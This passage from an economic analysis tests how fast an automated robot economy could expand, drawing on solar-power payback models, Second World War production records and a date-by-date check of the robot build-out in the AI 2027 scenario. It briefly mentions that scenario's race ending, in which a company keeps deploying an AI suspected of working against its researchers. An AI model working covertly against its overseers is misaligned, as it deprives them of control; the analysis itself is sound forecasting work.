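Some equipment may hardly get cheaper. Forethought notes in a caveat that one type of capital with a slow learning rate and no substitute could hold back the rest. By Amdahl's law, if half the cost of expanding the chain falls by a factor of 16 and the other half stays the same, the total cost falls by a factor of only 1.9.

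### How fast could it get in the end?

Taken literally, a learning curve of this kind gives an infinite number of robots at a fixed date. If n is three and the initial doubling time is one year, that date is 4.3 years away. Something must flatten the curve before then, and most arguments about the ultimate speed are about what would flatten it.

Forethought extrapolates its learning curves to the 100 trillion robots. This gives doubling times of a few days at the slow end of its range, a few hours in the middle, and less than a second at the fast end. The last figure mainly shows that the curve doesn't hold that far. As a separate check, Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it treats a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable upper bound on speed.

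Animals prove that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made, and it doesn't have to smelt metal or build a power grid. The comparison is therefore better evidence that no physical law forbids fast copying than it is for a particular doubling time.

Some readers found these speeds much too fast. In the comments under Forethought's post, one objected that solar panels take time to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Another accepted the objection for today's panels but replied that nothing in physics requires this to take a year instead of a day or two, and pointed out that duckweed doubles about that quickly.

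According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an economy that has stopped building things only workers need would grow at 0.48 a year instead of 1.15 if today's solar panels were its only source of power. Its doubling time would be 17 months instead of seven, so it could not double in the four to eight months given in Part 3.

In Part 4, Binder designs a solar power system that can be copied quickly. Most of a modern panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, so Binder designs this one to last one year. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, unrolls across the ground and is held down with steel staples. Two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, produce the electricity, and batteries made from iron ore store it for the night. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate as much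 energy as was used to make it.

The factories that make the film and batteries take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy, each has had little time to earn that energy back. If g is the growth rate per day, counting the factories raises the payback time to 10.4 + 154g days. At the energy limit, the growth rate times the payback time equals one, so

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1.

This gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for manufacturing and construction times raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across all of Binder's designs, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of transport and waiting at every link.

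These figures describe what physics might allow after decades of engineering. Nobody yet makes such perovskite cells on a large scale, and the battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, not a year. The design would also use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's current power supply. Binder thinks that seawater could supply more iodine and that cells without caesium should be possible. A scenario set in the first few years after full automation should use today's payback times, with an explanation for any assumed improvement.

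Even free energy would not make the rest of the economy grow this fast. In Binder's model, it raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel, machine tools and other capital goods then become the limit. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow an advanced economy much, but thinks robots, vehicles and chips might. These products need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing, and he finds their limits much harder to work out from physics.

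Part 3 gives a doubling time of four to eight months. One commenter estimated that an economy with everything built at a fifth of the size would double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run five times faster at that scale. Its products would weigh 125 times less, but seven doublings would make up for that. After about nine months, it would overtake a full-size economy that doubles once a year, and could then build full-size machines.

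The commenter admits that ovens and electric motors don't scale this way. A gear a fifth of the size also needs tolerances five times finer to mesh equally well, and precise gears are already among the scarcest parts of a robot. A smaller robot would need just as much computing, so a miniature economy would still have to get its chips from full-size plants.

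## Comparing the result with industries that expanded fast

A calculated growth rate reflects only the obstacles included in the calculation. Real factories also lose time to strikes, design changes and missing parts, and their managers sometimes find ways around obstacles that looked decisive in the calculation. Comparing the result with past expansions allows for both. If a scenario has robot output growing tenfold a year for years, and no similar industry has sustained even fivefold annual growth, the scenario could still be right, but its author should explain why this expansion would be faster.

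Historical records often give an annual multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. Its natural logarithm is the growth rate, so an industry whose output multiplies by 2.8 each year has a growth rate of 1.03 per year and doubles every eight months.

### Choosing fair cases

The past case and the scenario have to use the same measure. Suppose a new industry makes 100 robots in its first year and 200 in its second. Its yearly output has doubled, but the number of robots in service has tripled, from 100 to 300. Comparing that tripling with a wartime industry whose yearly output grew 2.8-fold would make the robot industry seem to be growing faster, when its output is growing more slowly. A footnote in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, makes a similar comparison between a 1940 plan for a force of 2,726 combat planes, which is a stock, and the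 almost 300,000 planes that American factories built over the next few years.

The products should also be about equally hard to make. A humanoid robot, with its motors, sensors and twenty or more precision gears, is closer to a fighter plane, which has thousands of parts, than to a shell, which has few.

Starting size matters because a small industry can grow by drawing on all the others. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reproduces official estimates of American munitions output in the Second World War. Output tripled in 1941, grew 3.7-fold in 1942 and 1.8-fold in 1943, and rose only 9 percent in 1944. By 1943, military spending had risen from 2 percent of GDP to 42 percent. Two more years of 3.7-fold growth after 1942 would have taken munitions output to more than twice the country's GDP. A robot industry would start far from that limit. Ten million humanoids at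 $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, well under 1 percent of annual world output. Particular parts, such as gears, would run short long before the size of the economy limited growth.

For the same reason, a single industry is a poor comparison for a whole economy. Munitions output grew 22-fold between 1940 and 1944, while American GDP grew 52 percent, and no more than 15 percent in any one year. The war is good evidence that one group of products can double in well under a year, but it is not a precedent for a whole automated economy doubling that fast, as in Binder's result.

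### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In 1942, three economists at the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw American war production under Donald Nelson, checked whether a real build-out could meet its schedule. Robert Nathan chaired the board's Planning Committee, Simon Kuznets led the committee's research, and Stacy May was the board's director of statistics. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* called Nathan "an all-out expansionist" who had helped to get an earlier armament plan, the Victory Program, adopted.

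The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show how the dispute developed. In February 1942 the committee discussed a top-down estimate based on national income of $105 to $110 billion in 1942 and about $125 billion in 1943. By that estimate, the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in the first year and $60 billion in the second. The plans of December 1941 were within this limit, at $35 billion for 1942. But the army, the navy and other agencies then each raised their requirements independently, and by March the goals totaled $62 billion for 1942 and $110 billion for 1943. With another $10 billion for the troops' pay and food, the 1943 goals would have taken almost all of that year's projected national income.

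Kuznets also worked from the bottom up, testing the programme against materials, plant and labour in turn, according to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. For 1942 he expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder. For 1943 he added copper and zinc, as well as steel and aluminium after allowing for essential civilian uses. Toolmakers would need more than two years to supply the number of some kinds of machine tool required in 1942. The programme also needed more workers and soldiers than the country could provide.

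May and Nathan told Nelson that the goals seemed "wholly impossible". Besides late deliveries, they feared that trying to meet such goals would lead the services to build new plants that had no materials, pile up half-finished goods that nobody could complete, and leave existing plants idle.

By September the goals had come down, and the economists had raised their estimates of what was feasible. The figures are in billions of dollars.

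| | Goal for 1942 | Feasible in 1942 | Goal for 1943 | Feasible in 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 62 | 40 | 110 | 60 |
| September 1942 | 55 | 45–47 | 97 | 75–80 |

The $97 billion includes the work that factories would fail to finish in 1942. The March estimates are in 1941 prices, so inflation may explain part of the increase in the feasible amounts. If inflation doesn't explain most of the increase, the first estimate for 1943 was too low.

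Kuznets based the September estimates mainly on how fast output had grown in recent months, rather than on the shortage of any one input. He suspected that many apparent shortages of material were really shortages of components, and that fixing one would expose the next. He also saw some merit in setting goals slightly out of reach, because they spur people on and put pressure on civilian production. But such goals work only if somebody keeps the output of different parts in balance, and factories were already well ahead of schedule on some easy items and well behind on many hard ones.

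Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, the army's supply chief, agreed that production needed better scheduling but rejected nearly everything else in the report. He recommended that it "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He called the data unreliable and thought the differences between Kuznets's probabilities were too small to justify changing the goals wholesale. He preferred to trust the president, Nelson and officers who knew about production.

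Somervell had a point about the data, since May and Nathan had warned in March that the totals were not precise. The rest of his case was weaker. At a board meeting on 6 October he admitted that the 1942 programme would probably run about three months late. A $55 billion programme spread evenly over fifteen months would produce $44 billion in the first twelve, close to the $45 to $47 billion that Kuznets had predicted.

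Two days later, Kuznets proposed a total of $75 billion for 1943. If aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies kept their full $49 billion, everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. The board could also keep the goals but schedule production to reach them three months late. Kuznets thought this would work just as well and meet less opposition. May added that copper supplies were 26 percent short and aluminium 14 percent. Another member, Thomas Blaisdell, warned that even these yearly figures were too favourable, because some new supplies would arrive only late in the year.

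On 13 October the board resolved that the programme could not be achieved and that Nelson would ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review it. HistoryNet describes the settlement as a compromise. The military accepted that its goals should not be far above the estimated maximum, and Nelson agreed to a Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium and which the services would help run. The economists' findings also implied that the invasion of Europe, which the army wanted in 1943, would have to wait until at least 1944.

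### Were the economists right?

Lacey, a military historian, thinks so. In a review quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Keep from All Thoughtful Men* (2012), Christopher Tassava writes that Lacey shows that all three were far-sighted about what the economy could do. In *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), Edelstein traces a key decision about the size of those forces to the dispute.

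The production figures mostly support the economists too. Later estimates are based on different prices and cover different things, so comparing growth is safer than comparing totals. Output would have had to grow 2.1-fold to rise from about $46 billion in 1942 to $97 billion in 1943. Kuznets's estimates implied 1.6- to 1.8-fold growth, and the five measures of war output that Landon-Lane and Rockoff collect grew 1.2- to 1.8-fold.

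This isn't a clean test, because smaller goals meant smaller orders. The shortages were also temporary. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then fell because orders fell. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that munitions may have been slow to arrive simply because plants take time to build. The timing in Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* fits that explanation, since spending on industrial construction peaked in 1942, a year or more before most kinds of munitions did. Kuznets was probably right about how much the country could make in 1943, but a planner who treated the 1942 copper shortage as a lasting limit would have been wrong within a year.

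Landon-Lane and Rockoff also doubt that the Controlled Materials Plan deserves its reputation for rescuing war production. Monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. The plan looks decisive in yearly totals because output rose from $32 billion in 1942, before the plan, to $56 billion in 1943. Monthly or quarterly figures, where they exist, are therefore better for comparing a scenario with a boom this fast.

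Experts have also underestimated how much industry could produce. When President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, no responsible officer in the War Department had suggested anything like it, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. American factories then averaged about that many a year from 1940 to 1945. The two cases differ partly because Roosevelt's call left years to build plants, whereas by autumn 1942 most of what factories could make in 1943 depended on plants and machine tools already on order.

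### How much a sudden demand speeds up production

In their robot study, Denain and Rivière look at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product, and compare the annual multiplier before and after the shock. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
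| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones, and there are reasons to treat both with care.

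The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry when Japan cut off its supply of natural rubber. Gropman's quarterly figures add up to about 8,400 tons in 1941, 22,500 in 1942, 232,000 in 1943 and 763,000 in 1944. Output therefore grew by factors of 2.7, 10.3 and 3.3. The geometric mean is about 4.5, close to Denain and Rivière's figure, but no single year was close to it. Output jumped when the new plants opened, rising from 10,500 tons in the first quarter of 1943 to 121,500 in the last. A tenfold year in a scenario is therefore believable if the plants are already nearly finished, but it can't be the first year, and it is unlikely to happen twice.

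FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Denain and Rivière report that wartime production went from artisan workshops to more than two million drones a year, which is impossible at the table's 1.32-fold annual growth. That multiplier is for the whole world, so it presumably includes an older hobby market that grew slowly. Counting only wartime production would have made FPV drones one of the fastest cases instead of the slowest.

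### From past booms to robots in 2030

Denain and Rivière apply these cases to their imagined leap in robotics at the end of 2027. They expect humanoid production to have reached about 200,000 a year by then, doubling every nine months instead of today's six. That starting point still looks reasonable, because at that rate production of 64,000 a year in autumn 2026 would grow to a little over 200,000 by the end of 2027.

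Doubling every nine months is an annual multiplier of 2.52. Raising it by a factor of 1.4 or 2.2 and letting production grow for three years gives

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ = 8.8 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ = 34 million.

Denain and Rivière put the range at roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

The top of that range is hard to defend from these cases because it requires production to grow more than fivefold a year for three years, which none of the six industries did. American fighter production sped up by a factor of 2.2, but from a slow start. An industry that already grows 2.5-fold a year has probably used up some of the easier ways to expand, so the same shock may speed it up less.

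A more cautious method is to apply each industry's growth after the shock directly to humanoid production. Starting from 200,000 a year, production would reach 4.4 million a year at the pace of American fighter production, 18 million at that of American tanks and 20 million at that of synthetic rubber. The other three cases give 1.4 million or less. But demand for a robot that can do most manual work could be far larger than any government's demand for tanks.

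Denain and Rivière made a separate estimate based on factory construction times and the supply of parts. The table compares the two estimates, in millions of robots a year at the end of 2030.

| | From past booms | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | Over 15 |
| Four-legged robots | 15–60 | 2–5 | 8–15 | 20 |
| Drones | 150–600 | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 |

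For humanoids, much of the gap comes from the time needed to build factories. If production keeps to its old pace in 2028 and speeds up only in 2029 and 2030, the calculation from past booms gives 6 to 15 million. That correction may be too large, because a wartime average measured from the start of the shock already includes some months of waiting for plants. The limited supply of gears accounts for the rest of the gap. Even if gear makers expanded as fast as Denain and Rivière think possible, they could supply only enough gears for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

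The two estimates largely agree for drones, whose makers can expand without purpose-built factories and don't need precision gears. This suggests that the estimates for the other two kinds of robot differ because of factories and gears.

For humanoids, 5 to 10 million is the better guide. Reaching it from 200,000 in three years takes growth of 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year, which is between the rates for American fighters and tanks. A scenario with 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would need either faster growth than any in the table or a larger starting industry.

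### What the wartime cases leave out

Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that American munitions output began to grow much faster in January 1942 and started to fall after December 1943. It stopped growing because the military needed less, so the peak wasn't a physical limit. But two years of fast growth can't show what would happen over ten. At the fighters' pace, output would multiply 22-fold in three years, about the longest period the evidence covers, and nearly 30,000-fold in ten.

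The United States also had a lot of unused capacity when it began. Carmakers converted their plants to make military vehicles, and unemployed people took jobs in them. J. W. Mason's *Guns and Ice Cream* calculates that annual military production rose by 80 percent of prewar GDP between 1939 and 1944, while civilian production fell by less than 4 percent, so nearly all the increase was extra output rather than converted civilian production. Some of it came from idle people and machines, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that munitions output grew fastest when unemployment was high. There was spare electricity capacity too. According to Gropman, generating capacity rose by only 26 percent between 1939 and 1944, because power companies pooled what they had. A robot boom that begins with busy factories and a crowded grid would have to build more new capacity.

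Governments could also order whole industries to change what they made, which a robot company can't do. The choice of cases favours speed as well. Five of the six industries sped up sharply, and people remember such booms better than the times when demand surged and output barely grew. Denain and Rivière add further cases in their notes, including satellites, weight-loss drugs and goods that ran short during the Covid pandemic, but consider them less comparable.

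The strongest argument for assuming faster growth than the historical record shows is that no earlier industry could manufacture its own workers. Labour constrained production in the Second World War. By June 1943, a third of the shipyards on the West Coast were behind schedule, and every production centre was short of workers. Kuznets had ranked labour as the second most serious limit on the war production programme, after irreplaceable foreign materials.

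Yet extra workers account for only a small part of the growth. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's figures show the munitions workforce growing from 4.4 million in September 1940 to 10.2 million three years later, a factor of 2.3, while output per worker rose by a factor of 7.7 as new plants opened and new workers learned their jobs. Total output therefore grew about 18-fold. The time needed to build a Liberty cargo ship fell from 105 days in July 1942 to a little over 50 days less than a year later. Robots might also shorten the learning, if what one robot learns can be copied to the rest, but they would still have to wait for new plants to open.

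Robot labour would also make little difference to assembling the first ten million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff once they were running, and people could fill those jobs. Their estimates leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up the expansion only after the first few waves of production. Past booms are therefore a reasonable guide to the first three years or so. Once tens of millions of capable robots are available to build mines, power stations and machine-tool factories, no past industry is comparable, and the growth rate has to be estimated with calculations like Binder's.

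## A complete check of the robot build-out in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human experts around the end of 2027 and then starts to rebuild the economy. It is a good scenario to test because they meant it as a forecast, added notes and calculations, and invited readers to dispute it. It has two endings. In the race ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts that AI down and builds safer ones. Both endings include a robot build-out in 2028, but on different dates.

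### The claims and their dates

| Date in the story | Ending | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | Slowdown | A tenth of American car plants, once converted, might make 100,000 robots a month |
| May 2028 | Slowdown | Special economic zones are running, mostly as factories for robots and industrial machinery |
| Mid-2028 | Slowdown | Projected output of all new kinds of robot reaches a million a month |
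| End of 2028 | Race | Output reaches a million new robots a month |
| End of 2028 | Race | The zones would double in about a year on their own, and trade makes them double faster |
| Early 2030 | Race | The robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean |

The mid-2028 figure is only a projection in the February chapter, and later chapters don't mention whether the factories met it. The race ending puts the same output six months later.

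The million robots also include much more than humanoids. The slowdown ending lists general-purpose humanoids, driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment. A note to the May chapter adds that many of the robots can't move and are really new kinds of machine tool. The race ending has no such list, but its appendix describes factories that make "a variety of robots".

### Mapping the chain

The two endings share an appendix that describes the plan. Unrolled into rounds, it looks like this:

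| Round | Who does the work | What it adds | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People in converted car plants, with AI telling them what to do | The first robots and machine tools | Gears, screws, motors and chips from existing makers |
| 1 | People and the first robots | New factories in the zones | Machinery, grid connections |
| 2 | Mostly robots | More factories, mining machines, solar panels | Metal from existing mines |
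| 3 | Robots | Their own mines and power supply | Mines and power plants started in round 2 |

AI 2027 deals with several of the usual obstacles. In the scenario, governments waive permits in the zones. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion by then, could buy the car plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Displaced workers take the factory jobs. The assumption about workers is safe, since Denain and Rivière estimate that building even ten million humanoids a year would need no more than about 120,000 factory staff.

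The map has the least detail on the supply of parts. In the scenario, AIs stay on the phone with every supplier to track each input. That would catch late deliveries and find spare stock, but it wouldn't increase the output of a gear maker whose machines already run day and night.

### Counting back from the output

Each output date implies a latest starting date for every step before it. The table uses ordinary lead times and generously assumes that each plant reaches full output on the day it opens.

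| Step | Ordinary lead time | Latest start for end of June 2028 | Latest start for end of December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting an American car plant | 6–10 months | August–December 2027 | February–June 2028 |
| New factory in China | 6–9 months at best | September–December 2027 | March–June 2028 |
| New factory in the West | 2 years or more | June 2026 or earlier | December 2026 or earlier |
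| Imported grinding machines for robot screws | 12–24 months | June 2026–June 2027 | December 2026–December 2027 |
| Large transformer in the US | 128–150 weeks | August 2025–January 2026 | February–July 2026 |

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain begins converting car plants in February 2028, later than every date in the June column. The race ending gives no month for the order, but it describes the zones after a passage set in mid-2028. If the order was placed then, only the fastest conversions and the fastest Chinese factories would be ready by the end of December, and only barely.

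The work would have to fit into the four and a half months between mid-February and the end of June. Converting the plants in that time means working 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast as usual, which doesn't seem far-fetched for a company with unlimited money and very good management. The grinding machines would have to arrive 2.7 to 5.3 times as fast as usual, and a transformer about seven times as fast, though a converted car plant already has its grid connection.

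These steps also follow one another. A screw maker has to install and test the grinders before it can make screws, and the robot factory has to wait for the screws. If the grinders with the shortest delivery time arrived in a fifth of the usual time, about two months would remain for everything else.

The zones have a similar problem. Governments announce them in February and they are running by May, but even the fastest new Chinese factories take twice as long. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) suggests that the first stage might have to use existing car factories, perhaps inside small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. That would make the May date believable, but the zones would contain old factories making new products, which the scenario doesn't mention.

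### A million of what?

A million robots a month is twelve million a year, and the size of that jump depends on what counts as a robot. The table compares that rate with Denain and Rivière's production estimates for 2025. In the fourth column, the growth is spread evenly over the three years to mid-2028. In the last column, each industry keeps to its present trend until OpenBrain's order in February 2028, except that humanoid production slows to the nine-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière assume.

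| What counts | Made in 2025 | Twelve million is | Doubling time over three years | Doubling time from the order to the end of June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 750 times as many | 3.8 months | 3½ weeks |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 21 times as many | 8.2 months | 5 weeks |
| Drones | 16 million | Fewer | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | Fewer | – | – |

The claim will seem absurd if "robots" means humanoids, but if drones count, the world passed a million a month some time ago. The United States already builds about a million cars a month, so if driverless cars count and every new car could drive itself, American factories would meet the target without converting any plants.

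But that reading doesn't fit the rest of the story. In the slowdown ending, most of the new robots work in factories and on building sites, and the later growth depends on that work, which robot vacuum cleaners can't do. The new robots also come on top of existing production, so today's drones don't count towards the total. Industrial arms are probably the fairest comparison, but even for them the jump is more sudden than the three-year average suggests. Production of arms now doubles about every eight years and would have to start doubling every five weeks.

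Counting machine tools as robots doesn't necessarily help either. The Chinese grinders that Leaderdrive buys cost 1.5 to 2 million yuan each, roughly eight times the price of a $30,000 humanoid. If only a tenth of the million robots a month were such machines, they would cost about $300 billion a year, as much as ten million humanoids.

The smaller claim about car plants is better supported. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume one robot for every car the plants used to make. Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures give a similar output of about 90,000 humanoids a month from a tenth of the industry. To reach a million a month, the remaining 900,000 robots must come from elsewhere. At one robot per car, making the full million would take the whole American car industry, or about 13 percent of the world's.

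Todd's weight-based method, which Alexander recommends for the details, gives about nine robots per car. At that rate, a tenth of American plants could make 940,000 robots a month, nearly the full million. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a LessWrong discussion of Todd's article, several commenters objected that humanoids have far more joints and precisely machined parts per kilogram than cars. Todd accepted a factor of two for this, which would reduce the figure to about 470,000.

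### Do the parts exist?

Making twelve million humanoids a year would take 72 million planetary reducers and 48 million cycloidal ones, about 24 times what the world makes now. If reducer supply doubles every two years, by mid-2028 there will be enough for about 118,000 humanoids a month. That would just cover the 100,000 a month from converted car plants, provided that humanoid makers get every reducer and that strain-wave gears don't run out first. Those gears might run out if Denain and Rivière's estimate of their supply is too high. A million humanoids a month would need more than eight times the mid-2028 supply of reducers.

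Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could multiply reducer output by 10 to 30, so a 24-fold increase is possible. But they expect that growth to take until 2030, starting from a surge at the end of 2027. The other shortfalls are smaller. Production would have to grow from its present level almost tenfold for torque sensors, eightfold for roller screws, and less than threefold for servo motors.

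Lithium came up in the LessWrong discussion as another possible limit, because a billion robots a year would need about ten times the world's current production. Twelve million would need only about 12 percent of it. Copper isn't a problem at this stage either. At 20 kilograms each, twelve million robots would use about 1 percent of what the world mines in a year.

Better designs could solve much of the reducer problem. In AI 2027, superintelligent AIs design robots that are better and cheaper than today's, and halving the number of reducers per robot would halve the shortage. Specialised equipment might need few precision gears or none. If no more than about a tenth of the million robots are humanoids, the existing trend in gear supply is enough. The scenario never gives the mix of robot types, although the number of parts needed depends on it more than on anything else.

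The scenario also relies on a robot industry that should exist by the time the order comes. According to one of its notes, several technology companies, such as Tesla, have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them by 2027. By IDC's count, companies outside China shipped only about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026. A Chinese build-out would have a much better start than an American one.

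### The wartime defence

Kokotajlo and colleagues know that their robot conversion is faster than any conversion in history. They base it on the conversion of the American economy in the Second World War, but assume it goes about five times faster because a million superintelligent AIs manage it. They call this speedup a reasonable guess and very uncertain.

Alexander's example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. The project had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander expects a superintelligence to get the same advantages, and notes that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

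The example doesn't quite support the dates. A fifth of three years is a little over seven months. Counted from the middle of February 2028, that ends in late September, three months after the date in the slowdown ending. Counted from mid-2028, it ends in early 2029, close to the race ending's date. Alexander describes the assumption as three years shrinking to one, a threefold speed-up, which would miss both dates by at least six months. He is "skeptical of this one", though he has only vague heuristics to base his objection on and thinks his co-authors have done their research.

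We can also apply the factor of five to growth rates. Suppose humanoid production is about 200,000 a year at the start of 2028 and, from the day of the order, grows at five times the continuous growth rate of American fighter or tank production during the war.

| Ending | At five times the fighter rate | At five times the tank rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, end of June 2028 | 130,000 a month | 310,000 a month |
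| Race, end of December 2028 | 350,000 a month | 1.1 million a month |

If all the robots were humanoids, the date in the slowdown ending would therefore be too early even with the speed-up in AI 2027. The date in the race ending could be met, but only if the build-out ran five times as fast as the tank build-out and did not have to wait for factories or gears.

The other argument for speed rests on a comment by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that their AIs would be as far above Musk as Musk is above ordinary construction managers. They take Huang's remark "with a massive grain of salt", and say they would otherwise project much faster growth. The example is better evidence for fast installation than for fast manufacturing, because Musk's builders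 were installing chips that a supplier had already made, whereas most of the machines needed for a robot boom would have to be made first.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion starts from similar premises but expects fewer robots at first. The commenter thinks a superintelligence could plan the refitting of existing factories within a week, and that the refitting would take six months and yield about a million humanoids a year, a twelfth of the rate in *AI 2027*. The commenter then expects a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence, which would require production to double every 18 days for the second six months. Todd agreed that a fivefold speed-up over human management sounded plausible. Another commenter couldn't picture so many car plants converting so quickly, and recalled that Musk had trouble getting suppliers to make even an unusually shaped car door.

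Denain and Rivière's forecast deliberately leaves out superintelligent direction, so its plausible range of only 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after the surge begins is a weaker counterargument than it looks. The forecast does help measure how much the AI has to contribute. To pass the top of the range within four and a half to six months, the AI would have to compress three years of work by a factor of six to eight, somewhat more than the factor of five.

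### From a million a month to the oceans

To estimate growth after 2028, Kokotajlo and colleagues start with a car factory. They estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year and, using the Empire State Building's weight per square foot, that the plant itself weighs well under a million tons. Scaling their figures by floor area gives a weight of about 600,000 tons, so the plant produces its own weight in cars in less than five months. From this they suggest that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year.

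That argument leaves out most of the chain. An assembly plant buys its steel, motors and batteries from other factories, whose buildings and machines also have to double. Forethought's ratio for American manufacturing avoids this mistake by counting only the value that each factory adds, and it gives a doubling time of about two years instead of five months.

Even so, the conclusion that doubling takes about a year agrees with better calculations. With today's methods and plants running day and night, Binder's automated economy doubles in 1.2 years once he includes delays, and with better methods it doubles in four to eight months. Those figures assume that the economy reinvests everything. In the race ending, the zones also make weapons and consumer goods, and only "the majority" of new capacity goes into further expansion. If they reinvest 60 percent, the doubling time is about two years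 with today's methods and about 7 to 13 months with Binder's improved methods. So a doubling time of a year is reasonable for zones run by a superintelligence that has already redesigned the factories.

Trade with the human economy would shorten this at first, as AI 2027 says. Suppose the zones have $2 trillion of capital, would double in a year by themselves, and import another $1 trillion of machinery a year. Their first doubling takes about 8 months, the second 9.5, and the third 10.5. The imports matter less as the zones grow, so with no other change, growth slows towards one doubling a year.

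The story, however, requires growth to speed up, because by early 2030 the robots have filled the old zones, new zones around the world and large parts of the ocean. Denain and Rivière's floor-space estimate implies that assembly plants for twelve million humanoids a year would cover about 12 square kilometres. If suppliers, mines and power plants take up a thousand times as much, the robot economy would cover 12,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028. Doubling once a year, it would cover about 28,000 by the end of February 2030, slightly less than Belgium. To cover one percent of the ocean, about 3.6 million square kilometres, it would have to grow to 300 times its starting area, doubling every seven weeks for fourteen months.

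Growth that fast would also make metal supply a problem again. With yearly doubling, the robots would not use a tenth of today's copper output until about 2032. If robot production grew 300-fold by early 2030, it would need more than three times the copper that the world's mines now produce. AI 2027 predicts that the robot economy will open its own mines, including on the seabed, before it outgrows the existing ones. This is possible, because at five times the normal speed, a mine on an already studied deposit would take about six months to build. But mining capacity would then have to double every few weeks as well.

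Kokotajlo and colleagues do mention such speeds. They point out that insects and plants can double in weeks, and that an artificial alga might one day double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. But they present these as eventual possibilities. They summarise their own story as economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. That would shorten today's doubling time of about twenty years to seven and a half months. At that pace, the robot economy would cover an area about the size of Denmark by early 2030.

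Even doubling every seven and a half months would be too fast for an economy that runs on today's solar panels, which by Binder's estimate can't double in less than 1.09 years. The robots in the story cover the prairies with solar panels. AI 2027 also suggests fusion as a possible energy source, but a new source would have to be spreading by 2029 to make a difference.

### Later revisions

The dates have moved since 2025. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the *AI 2027* website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median estimates were somewhat later. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, revised one of its main inputs. Two of its forecasters now think that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months rather than every five and a half. Taken alone, this change makes their forecasts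 earlier.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not agreed to delay it. A footnote that one reader quotes has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe limits on robot production, which means doubling about every 16 months. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as roughly doubling every year. The group therefore still thinks a robot economy could grow very fast.

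A later date for superintelligence would make the first year of the build-out easier, though lead times would stay the same. If superintelligence came at the beginning of 2031 instead of in February 2028, and production kept doubling every nine months until then, makers would already be making about three million humanoids a year. Reducer supply, still doubling every two years, would be enough for about four million by mid-2031. Reaching twelve million would then take a threefold increase in reducers instead of more than eightfold.

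### Verdict on each claim

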